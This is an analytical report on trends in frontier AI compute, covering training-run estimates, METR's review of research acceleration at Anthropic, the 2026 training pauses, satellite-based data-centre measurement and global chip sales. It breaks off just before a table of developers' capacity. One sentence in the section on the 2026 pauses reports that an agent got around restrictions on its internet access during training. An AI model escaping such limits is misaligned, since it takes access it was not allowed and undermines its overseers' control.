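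A company's total compute limits the size of a training run but does not determine it, because the same chips also serve customers and run experiments. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 320,000 H100-equivalents for three months at 40% utilisation, or half as many for six months. If Anthropic could spare only a third of that capacity for one run, Mythos would have been smaller than Grok 4. "On trend" is also imprecise, because 10²⁷ FLOP is close to the trend if compute grew 4x a year from GPT-4, but little more than a third of the trend value at 5x a year.

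The writer Benjamin Todd considered a different possibility. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic may have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. His evidence is the price of Mythos, which is about five times as high and could mean that the model is about five times as large. He also lists three other explanations:

- The result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after lagging on the index.
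- Models could be learning general skills that help them with many kinds of long task.
- AI could be making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

Todd finds the fluke and the compute increase the most plausible, without ruling out the others.

A model's price is an indirect guide to its training compute. Under the 6ND formula, training a model with five times as many active parameters takes five times the compute if the amount of data stays the same, and 25 times if the data grow in proportion. But a developer can also charge more because the model is better or because the developer has too few chips to meet demand. Todd himself notes that the price of renting compute had risen 30% in four months and that Anthropic's revenue was growing faster than the available compute could sustain.

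Greenblatt's guess and Todd's suggestion are compatible, because the first concerns the level of compute and the second an increase at one company. Suppose Anthropic had trained its previous generation with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well below the record. A fivefold increase would then bring Mythos to 10²⁷, which would be a large step for Anthropic but not an unusual level for the industry. How unusual the step was for Anthropic depends on when the company had last scaled up. A fivefold increase in two months would be extraordinary, but over a year it would match the usual growth of 5x per year. The release date of Opus 4.6 does not settle the timing, because a developer can release several models built on the same pretraining run.

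Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, returned to the capability trend from before Mythos. This fits the idea that Mythos gained from being a larger and more expensive model, although Anthropic may have finished most of the work on Opus 4.7 before it could use the improvements made for Mythos. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but withheld the details. Todd expects that an unusually large increase in compute could not continue at the same rate, which would make it a one-time jump rather than a lasting rise in the growth rate.

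### Evidence from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since examined Anthropic's internal data. It had access to the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. METR's summary of the material, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, records of algorithmic improvements, and about 15 staff interviews. Anthropic withheld some information that it considered too sensitive.

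METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR roughly guessed that AI's help with research accounted for 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

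Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analysis choices, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow. These problems affect the finding about compute less, because METR could look at Anthropic's compute figures directly.

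A rough calculation shows how much extra compute it would have taken to explain the result. Suppose that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose also that compute had been growing 5x a year and efficiency 3x, for a combined 15x. To raise the index 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow

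15^1.9 ≈ 170x a year.

If efficiency still grew 3x a year, training compute would have to grow about 57x a year. Even the lower figure of 1.3 would require growth of about 11x a year. METR would almost certainly have noticed an increase that large in the company's own records, so its confidence is understandable.

The same calculation leaves room for a smaller increase in compute growth. If Anthropic's training compute had gone from growing 5x a year to growing 7x, the index would have risen only 1.12 times as fast, so METR could still truthfully say that faster compute growth did not cause a near-doubling. Its finding is therefore strong evidence against a surge in Anthropic's compute growth, but much weaker evidence against a modest increase. It also makes it less likely that Todd's compute explanation accounts for the whole year's progress, though Mythos itself could still have been an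 unusually large run.

METR did not publish how fast Anthropic's training compute grew, so readers cannot tell whether it rose by 3x or 8x a year, or how it compared with the industry trend. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed the company to redact any non-public information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster.

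Public benchmark scores cannot fill this gap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the original Epoch Capabilities Index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Either better methods or a larger training run could explain this score.

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of its own models. This measures how poorly a model predicts text it did not see in training, so lower is better. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the company's figures show little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The loss then began to improve with GPT-5.3 and had improved greatly by GPT-6.2.

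This pattern could mean that OpenAI returned to larger pretraining runs in 2026, but better algorithms or data would also lower the loss. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, thought much of the recent acceleration in AI research came from using compute more efficiently. The measurements may also be unreliable, because OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on, and it changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the comparison. The researcher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Even if the improvement is real, the series covers only pretraining, so it would not show any growth in RL compute.

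### Unreleased models and the pauses of 2026

Training compute estimates usually come after a model's release, so they miss unreleased models. METR's report covers three models that Anthropic had not released, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. METR puts the acceleration in capabilities at 1.9, higher than an earlier Anthropic estimate of 1.7, because METR's figure includes newer internal models.

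The delay between training and release also affects how fast compute appears to grow. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. If frontier compute grows 5x a year, a developer who shortens this delay by six months releases a model with 2.2 times the training compute otherwise expected at that date. Longer delays would reduce the compute of the largest publicly known model at a given date, even if the underlying training runs kept growing at the same rate.

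Safety incidents gave companies a reason for longer delays in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on RL training aimed at deployment, and its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. After an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, OpenAI had by 25 September announced a broader pause of tool-use work on its most capable models. The Associated Press described this as a pause in training the company's latest models and reported that training would resume once OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards.

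On 12 September, between these announcements, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He did not announce a pause, and Anthropic kept completing training runs into the autumn.

The August pauses were too short to have much effect on the trend. At 5x a year, a two-week delay lowers the largest run on a given date by about 6%. A good estimate of a single run can be off by a factor of three, and lowering the largest run by that much would take an eight-month delay. The broader OpenAI pause could matter more if it lasted, and repeated pauses could reduce growth for as long as they continued. The pauses cannot explain why Astra appears to be below the trend. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, so an August pause could have affected only the last part of its training, and the September pause came too late. A single delay followed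 by growth at the old rate would show up as a downward jump in the largest runs of late 2026 and 2027.

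## The size of the largest clusters and data centres

A developer can keep a model's training compute secret much more easily than a data centre that needs as much electricity as a city. Outsiders can estimate a data centre's size from satellite images and permits, often before a model trained there comes out. The record for the largest site has grown about 3.3x a year since August 2024, compared with 2.5x a year for the largest systems between 2019 and early 2025. Comparing similar systems in the same units removes most of this difference.

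### Growth from 2019 to early 2025

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on about 500 systems from these years. It counted a system as an AI supercomputer if its chips were on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the largest such system at the time. Its sources included company announcements, the Top500 list of scientific supercomputers, Epoch AI's database of models and an automated search that found over 20,000 websites.

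In a trend line fitted to the 57 systems that ranked among the ten largest when they started operating, performance grew 2.5x a year. More chips and faster chips each contributed 1.6x. Power grew 2.0x a year, and the cost of hardware grew 1.9x. The rates for company-owned systems are higher and depend on the number format.

| Systems | Performance (90% interval) | Number of chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
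| All owners, 16-bit | 2.54x (2.35x to 2.74x) | 1.60x | 1.95x |
| Companies, 16-bit | 2.69x (2.47x to 2.92x) | 1.82x | 2.16x |
| Companies, fastest format on each chip | 3.00x (2.76x to 3.27x) | 1.83x | 2.16x |
| Companies, 8-bit, from July 2021 | 3.17x (2.78x to 3.61x) | 2.14x | 2.57x |

Government and university systems grew only 1.9x a year, but they had started out larger. The leading system in 2019 was Summit, a scientific machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 V100s. The 8-bit series begins two and a half years later than the others because few earlier systems supported that format, so its higher growth rate may reflect the later period as much as the change of format.

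The dataset compiled by Pilz and colleagues covers only 10-20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about 43% of Meta's chips, less than 4% of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's chips. The largest system it lists for June 2024 is a Meta cluster of 24,576 H100s, but Epoch AI now estimates that a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s by August of that year. Such a large gap could easily distort an estimated growth rate, although the fit to 57 systems is less sensitive to any single system than a fit to record-holders alone would be.

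### How to measure a data centre from outside

AI chips are packed unusually close together. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes an Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs that draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary server rack. Removing the resulting heat usually takes large cooling units on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them.

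Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers turn such images into an estimate of computing power. They count the cooling units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The total heat that the units can remove gives the power available to the computing equipment, or IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

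Unless the owner has disclosed the chips, the researchers infer the likely type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. Dividing IT power by the power that each chip and its share of the server need gives the number of chips. They then convert this to H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × 8-bit peak speed per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵).

Permits for backup generators, company filings and drone footage help check the result. According to Epoch AI, estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The worst errors come from misidentified equipment. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

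The method can correct exaggerated company claims, as with Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that the site had reached one gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI had found only 350 megawatts of cooling there. The company advertised 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s, but Epoch AI's estimate for that month is 280,000 H100-equivalents. Accepting the company's figure would have put the record at seven times its February 2025 level.

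By June, the evidence for an expansion was much stronger. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* cites a company filing that listed at least 220,000 additional chips and over 400 additional megawatts. The visible cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power, and the gas turbines that supply the site could support about 900. Both figures agreed well with the filing.

Power alone is a poor guide to computing capacity because some chips perform more computation per watt. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has 824 megawatts but 1,019,000 H100-equivalents.

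### The record since August 2024

In 2026, Epoch AI used these estimates to track the largest AI data centre over time. The table combines that study's results with later estimates for Colossus 2 and gives the projections for 2027 and 2028.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion (Google) | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
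| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |
| Summer 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,100,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |
| *October 2027* | *Goodnight (Google)* | *2,000,000* |
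| *November 2027* | *Cedar Rapids (QTS)* | *3,500,000* |
| *January 2028* | *Hyperion (Meta)* | *3,700,000* |

A trend line through the past records gives growth of 3.3x a year, or a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI reports ten past records, but its published data list only the nine shown here, which run up to May 2026. A line fitted to these nine also gives 3.3x. Colossus 2 was still a projection at the time, and adding its two later estimates raises the rate only to about 3.4x.

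The growth rate is very uncertain because it is based on so few points. Epoch AI expects a record site's true capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of the estimate, and its opening date within three months, 80% of the time. To test the effect of such errors, Epoch AI randomly altered the data 1,000 times, each time identifying the record-holders again and refitting the line. The middle 90% of the results ran from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. Epoch AI calls this range illustrative because it does not include every source of error.

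A missed site would be one such source, and Epoch AI thinks at least one record is probably missing. If a company had already had a site with 150,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, the first two records would drop out of the series and the fitted rate would fall from 3.3x to 2.5x a year. Adding a missed site to the later part of the series would raise the rate.

Epoch AI did not expect any site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The plateau may not be entirely flat, because Colossus 2 itself kept growing. It had 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August 2026, when Epoch AI projected 1.8 million for early 2027, and by November it was about halfway between those figures. Projects can also fall behind schedule, as Prometheus did. The 2026 study projected that it would reach a million H100-equivalents in October, but Epoch AI's latest estimate is 770,000.

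If Hyperion opens on time, the record will have grown 2.2x a year between November 2026 and January 2028, and about 3.0x a year since Colossus 1 first opened. Epoch AI reviewed the known sites that could plausibly set a record and concluded that growth was unlikely to exceed 3.3x a year through 2028. The power capacity of the largest site seems likely to grow even more slowly. The biggest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Capacity would then have grown about 1.5x a year from Colossus 2's 1,246 megawatts, compared with 2.0x in the earlier period, though better chips can offset part of this slower growth in power.

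### Is 3.3x faster than before?

The closest match to Epoch AI's 3.3x is the 3.17x rate for company-owned systems in 8-bit performance, and 3.3x is only 4% higher. The 2.5x rate is less comparable because it includes slower-growing government systems, while companies have owned every record site since 2024. It also uses 16-bit performance, whereas Epoch AI uses 8-bit. Even the gap between 2.5x and 3.3x is only about one standard error if one treats the simulated range as an ordinary 90% interval.

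Another way to look for an acceleration is to extend each of the earlier rates from March 2025, when Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100-equivalents, to November 2026.

| Earlier rate | Predicted record, November 2026 | Colossus 2 relative to prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x, all owners, 16-bit | 930,000 | 1.6 times |
| 2.69x, companies, 16-bit | 1,060,000 | 1.4 times |
| 3.17x, companies, 8-bit | 1,390,000 | 1.06 times |

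Recent Nvidia chips gain about as much speed from 8-bit numbers as the H100 does, so their H100-equivalents are about the same in either format. The choice of format therefore cannot explain why Colossus 2 is above the 2.5x line. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, the excess is real, but it is measured against an average that includes 2019 and 2020, when companies were building much smaller systems.

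The remaining differences between the studies are harder to correct for. A trend line through the ten largest systems changes gradually, while the record for the largest system rises in jumps. In Pilz and colleagues' list, the record grew only 1.5x a year from Summit in June 2019 to Meta's cluster in June 2024, then rose eightfold in nine months when xAI built Colossus 1. Judged by the record alone, growth since 2024 would look like a very strong acceleration, partly because government machines held the record in the slow years and company systems were missing from the data, as the Papillion site shows.

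Epoch AI started its series in August 2024 because the investment boom that followed ChatGPT was then beginning to produce finished data centres. Growth measured from the start of a construction boom will usually be faster than a long-run average, even if nothing new happened in 2025 or 2026. There are also too few data points since 2024 to show whether growth sped up again during the boom.

The periods also overlap. Colossus 1 helped raise the earlier rate and is also near the start of the newer series. If its construction was a one-time jump, it made growth before March 2025 look faster than usual, which would partly hide a later acceleration. The evidence is consistent with no change in the growth of company data centres, but also with a moderate acceleration.

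### What this growth implies for training runs

Data-centre growth has to be combined with the growth in run length before comparing it with training compute. Pilz and colleagues found that company systems, measured in the fastest format on each chip, grew 3.0x a year. Run length grew about 1.4x a year, and the product is 4.2x, the same as Sevilla and Roldán's estimate for frontier training compute since 2018. The newer rate gives

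3.3 × 1.4 ≈ 4.6x a year,

which is still between 4x and 5x. The fastest-growing data centres on record are therefore what one would expect if training compute had simply kept to its old trend.

This calculation assumes that the largest training run keeps using the same share of the largest site at the same utilisation. Site growth is also uncertain, and its simulated range of 2.3x to 5.1x means training compute could be growing by 3.2x to 7.1x a year. If runs have stopped getting longer, the central estimate is 3.3x, which would be a slowdown.

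Pilz and colleagues also estimated the system performance that each of the largest training runs needed, assuming 40% utilisation. This requirement grew 3.4x a year, which was not statistically significantly different from the 3.0x growth of company systems (p = 0.18). Throughout the period, the largest company systems had about ten times the performance that the largest runs needed. Training runs could therefore have grown faster than the largest sites for a while without exceeding their capacity, or failed to speed up when the sites did.

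The capacity of Colossus 2 gives an idea of the largest run that a single site could support. Suppose one developer used all of it for three months (7.8 million seconds), with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100-equivalent for 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation:

1,475,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, the old trend reaches 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in early December 2026 at 4x a year and 8.0 × 10²⁷ at 5x. The hypothetical run falls within this range. It is also within the range if the trend starts from GPT-3 (2.6 × 10²⁷ to 1.1 × 10²⁸), but slightly above it if the trend line passes through half of GPT-4's compute (1.7 to 4.0 × 10²⁷).

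| Use of Colossus 2 | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Three months, 40% utilisation, 16-bit | 4.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 30% utilisation | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 50% utilisation | 5.8 × 10²⁷ |
| 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 9.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 8-bit, 23% utilisation | 5.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Six months, 16-bit | 9.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Six months, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10²⁸ |
| A third of the site, three months, 16-bit | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which would double the total if utilisation stayed the same. But utilisation may fall. DeepSeek-V3's training run achieved 23% of its 8-bit peak, and at that rate the switch adds only about 15%.

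December 2026 is also a generous date for the comparison, because the trend describes models by release date. If a three-month run started in early November, when Colossus 2 reached this size, the model could not be released until about February or March 2027. In March 2027, four years after GPT-4, the trend reaches 5.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 4x a year and 1.25 × 10²⁸ at 5x, so the standard three-month run would fall just short of the lower line. A six-month run would finish in May at 9.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be on trend, between that month's values of 6.4 × 10²⁷ and 1.6 × 10²⁸.

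To stay near its old trend in early 2027, frontier training would therefore need the whole of the largest known data centre for a single run. That run would clearly exceed the trend only if it lasted six months and used 8-bit numbers at high utilisation. The rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra's training compute, on the standard assumptions, is 0.8 to 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a fifth of what Colossus 2 could do in three months.

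### Why a data centre is not a training cluster

Several developers appear to share Colossus 2. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, as users of the site. Reflection AI, a startup that builds open models, signed up for capacity there in June 2026, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster* by measuredai. Cursor had already used the site for reinforcement learning on its Composer model. The site can therefore run several training runs at once while other chips there serve customers.

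A data centre's owner also may not be the company training models there. SpaceXAI still owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to take all of its capacity. The deal gave Anthropic 276,000 H100-equivalents but added no chips to the site.

The chips in a data centre may also lack the fast connections that a training run needs. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them. Pilz and colleagues use a narrower definition that requires a single campus, but they could rarely confirm how the chips were connected. They did not exclude systems with weak networks, partly because upgrading the network usually costs only 10-20% of the system's total price.

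A training cluster can fill a data centre or take up only part of it, as Abilene shows. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 GB200s there, as press reports suggest, the cluster had about 250,000 H100-equivalents. This is also Epoch AI's estimate for the whole site from December 2025 until at least late March 2026. The site had doubled by late May and doubled again by November. OpenAI could therefore have used nearly all of Abilene for a run early in the year, but the same cluster would have taken up only half the site in June.

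The reported number of GPUs is more believable because it agrees with Epoch AI's estimate. It also means OpenAI may have trained Astra on a cluster about half the size of the largest data centre of the time, New Carlisle, which had 470,000 H100-equivalents in December. The later growth of Abilene will affect frontier training compute only if OpenAI uses the added chips for a larger run.

### Training across several sites

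A developer can also combine data centres into a training cluster larger than any one of them. In a common arrangement, each site holds a copy of the model and trains on different data, and the sites regularly exchange the parameter changes they have calculated. For a model with a trillion parameters and two bytes for each change, each site sends and receives 2 terabytes per exchange, which takes 16 seconds over a connection of one terabit per second in each direction. If the chips had to wait that long after every training step, they could sit idle much of the time, so the sites need very fast connections or a method that exchanges changes less often.

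It is unclear how often developers train a model across several sites. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google trained Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way. But Epoch AI describes clusters that span several campuses as uncommon and says developers have demonstrated them only below frontier scale. Part of the disagreement may be about distance, because linking neighbouring data centres is much easier than linking sites in different states.

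Developers should have more reason to spread training across sites if power becomes harder to get in one place. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated past growth to estimate that the largest system would need 9 gigawatts in 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, and expected developers to respond by training across several locations. Developers could need to do this earlier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents in two years if the trend continued. The first known site expected to reach that size is Cedar Rapids, in November 2027.

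Moving to several sites could make training compute jump without any change in data-centre growth. Suppose the largest site grows 2.5x a year and a developer moves from one such site to two of equal size. Its total cluster grows 5x that year, then growth returns to 2.5x a year unless the developer keeps adding sites. The series for the largest single data centre would still show 2.5x growth. Because developers can add sites, a plateau in that series during 2027 would not necessarily slow the growth of training compute.

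A developer that can train this way is limited by the total number of chips it controls and can spare from other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the power capacity the company disclosed. That is more than the whole of Colossus 2.

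## Installed accelerators worldwide and at the leading developers

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The computing power sold each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Growth was therefore fastest before the first reasoning models and the US policies of 2025.

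### How Epoch AI estimates chip sales

Most chipmakers do not publish how many AI chips they sell. For Nvidia, the largest, Epoch AI starts from the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing products. It splits this revenue among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each model's revenue by its price, taken from media and analyst reports, to estimate the number of chips. It converts these numbers to H100-equivalents in the same way as for data centres.

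In the first quarter of 2025, for example, Nvidia sold an estimated $19.3 billion of B200s at about $37,000 each, or 521,000 chips. A B200 has 2.53 times the peak speed of an H100, so these chips count as 1.32 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI does much the same for AMD. For Google's TPUs, it estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which manages their production, and divides this by a price calculated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon has disclosed some totals for its Trainium2 chip, and Epoch AI fills the gaps with evidence from large data centres and analysts. The Huawei figures come directly from outside analysts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals that usually extend about 1.5-fold in each direction for a single chip and quarter. The Nvidia estimates are the most reliable and the Amazon ones the least.

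Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Both figures exclude China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Using Huang's numbers would add about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the stock at the time. Nearly all of the additional Blackwell chips would be added to 2025, so recent growth may be slightly faster than Epoch AI estimates.

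Some gaps in the data have little effect on estimated growth. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but sales have grown so quickly that chips old enough to retire are a small part of the total. It also spreads each company's sales evenly over a financial quarter, which makes the timing of a change uncertain by a few weeks.

The starting dates of the data matter more, because the Nvidia figures begin in 2022 and the Google figures late that year, but those for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that these three makers accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024 and expects their late addition to have little effect on the growth rate. But in its own quarterly table, they account for a quarter of the computing power sold in the first three months of 2024, all of which enters the series at once. Sales in the last quarter of 2024 were 3.6 times those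 of a year earlier for all makers in the data, but only 2.9 times for Nvidia and Google.

The choice of unit can also change the growth rate. H100-equivalents measure theoretical peak speed, while an index that Epoch AI introduced in November 2026 also includes memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year on this index, compared with 2.6x for 8-bit computing power. Comparing the 4.6x with an older rate in H100-equivalents would show an acceleration caused entirely by the change of unit.

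### How fast the stock is growing

Epoch AI first published this series in January 2026, when the total was over 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that these chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average power consumption. The later figure of 20 million covers sales through the end of 2025.

The table adds up the quarterly estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents. The rows in italics show what would happen if annual sales grew 2.5x from 2026 onwards.

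| Year | Sold during the year | Total sold by year-end | Growth of annual sales | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | 0.28 | – | – |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.6x | 5.6x |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 4.1x | 4.4x |
| 2025 | about 13 | about 20 | 2.5x | 2.9x |
| *2026* | *33* | *53* | *2.5x* | *2.6x* |
| *2027* | *82* | *135* | *2.5x* | *2.6x* |
| *2028* | *205* | *340* | *2.5x* | *2.5x* |

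The total's measured growth is too high in 2023 because the count leaves out chips sold before 2022, and in 2024 because the data first include three of the chipmakers that year. For 2025, Epoch AI reports that the stock tripled and additions grew 2.7x.

The stock's growth rate drifts towards that of sales because the stock is the sum of past sales. If annual sales A have been growing by a constant factor g for a long time, the stock is

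A × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = A × g / (g − 1).

This is a fixed multiple of the latest year's sales, so the stock also grows by g. At 2.5x a year, the stock settles at 1.67 times annual sales, so 60% of all chips are less than a year old. The surge of 2023 and 2024 left the stock small compared with new sales, so it is still growing slightly faster than they are. The stock can therefore keep growing quickly for a year or two after sales slow. The 2.6x growth in 8-bit computing power that Epoch AI reported in November 2026 is close to the calculated rate.

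Epoch AI also estimates that global computing capacity has grown 3.3x a year on average since 2022 (90% interval: 2.7x to 4.1x). However, it fitted this trend to quarterly sales rather than total capacity. The two would have grown at the same rate if sales had grown steadily, but sales growth was uneven. Fitting only the complete quarters in the same table gives 3.9x a year, which is within the interval. Both averages combine the 2023 surge with the slower growth that followed, so neither is a good estimate of the current rate.

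Epoch AI previously estimated that computing power from Nvidia chips had grown 2.3x a year since 2019. That estimate and the 3.3x cover different makers and different years, so the difference between them doesn't by itself show an acceleration. Even over the same period, from the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia's sales alone grew 3.3x a year, compared with 3.9x for all makers in the data.

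The average growth rate also depends on the starting year. Nvidia's sales barely rose during 2022, from 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter to 77,000 in the fourth, and then grew almost sixfold in a year. This surge raises an average that starts in 2022 more than one that starts in 2019. The difference between 2.3x and 3.3x would exist even if growth had not changed after 2024.

### New chips since the 2023 surge

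Following the same makers from year to year is a better test, so the next table includes only Nvidia and Google, which are in the data throughout.

| Quarter | Sold (million H100-equivalents) | Growth over a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | 0.53 | 5.9x |
| Q1 2024 | 0.69 | 5.9x |
| Q2 2024 | 0.82 | 3.4x |
| Q3 2024 | 1.02 | 2.6x |
| Q4 2024 | 1.52 | 2.9x |
| Q1 2025 | 2.14 | 3.1x |
| Q2 2025 | 2.52 | 3.1x |
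| Q3 2025 | 3.17 | 3.1x |

The surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most of the new computing power came from Nvidia's H100. Growth had already fallen by half when OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024.

Growth then recovered a little, from 2.6x to 3.1x. This is the only sign of an acceleration in the table, and it began in the last quarter of 2024, before the change of administration. Nvidia started selling Blackwell chips in that quarter, and they made up a third of the computing power the two companies sold. The new chips are therefore a more likely explanation than federal policy. Demand created by reasoning models could have contributed, although the first was only a few months old.

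Newer data suggest that the recovery did not last. Across all makers, a line fitted to the seven quarters from the start of 2024 to September 2025 gives growth of 2.7x a year. Epoch AI's estimate for the period since 2024, updated in November 2026, is about 2.5x. Some evidence suggests that growth slowed further within this period, but Epoch AI says the slowdown is not statistically significant and may be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July 2026.

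A new chip generation can make growth in a single quarter look unusually fast. The computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips shipped rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models. Shipments in the third quarter of 2025 were an estimated 0.8 million H100-equivalents, so growth over the year was 2.5x, the same as the general trend.

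The companies that own the largest data centres have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected total AI spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year. The combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

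Spending is a poor proxy for training compute because the computing power a dollar buys changes unevenly. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, estimated spending on Nvidia's AI chips rose 1.4-fold, but the computing power sold doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. Over the longer period since 2023, chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year. Combined with 1.7-fold annual growth in spending, that accounts for the roughly 2.5-fold annual growth in new capacity (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5). Capital spending also pays for buildings and power equipment, and most of the chips it buys are not used for the largest training run.

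### How much the leading developers have

Cloud companies own most AI chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the chips they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity available to five developers for research, training and running models. The figures for 2024 come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). All figures are in thousands of H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

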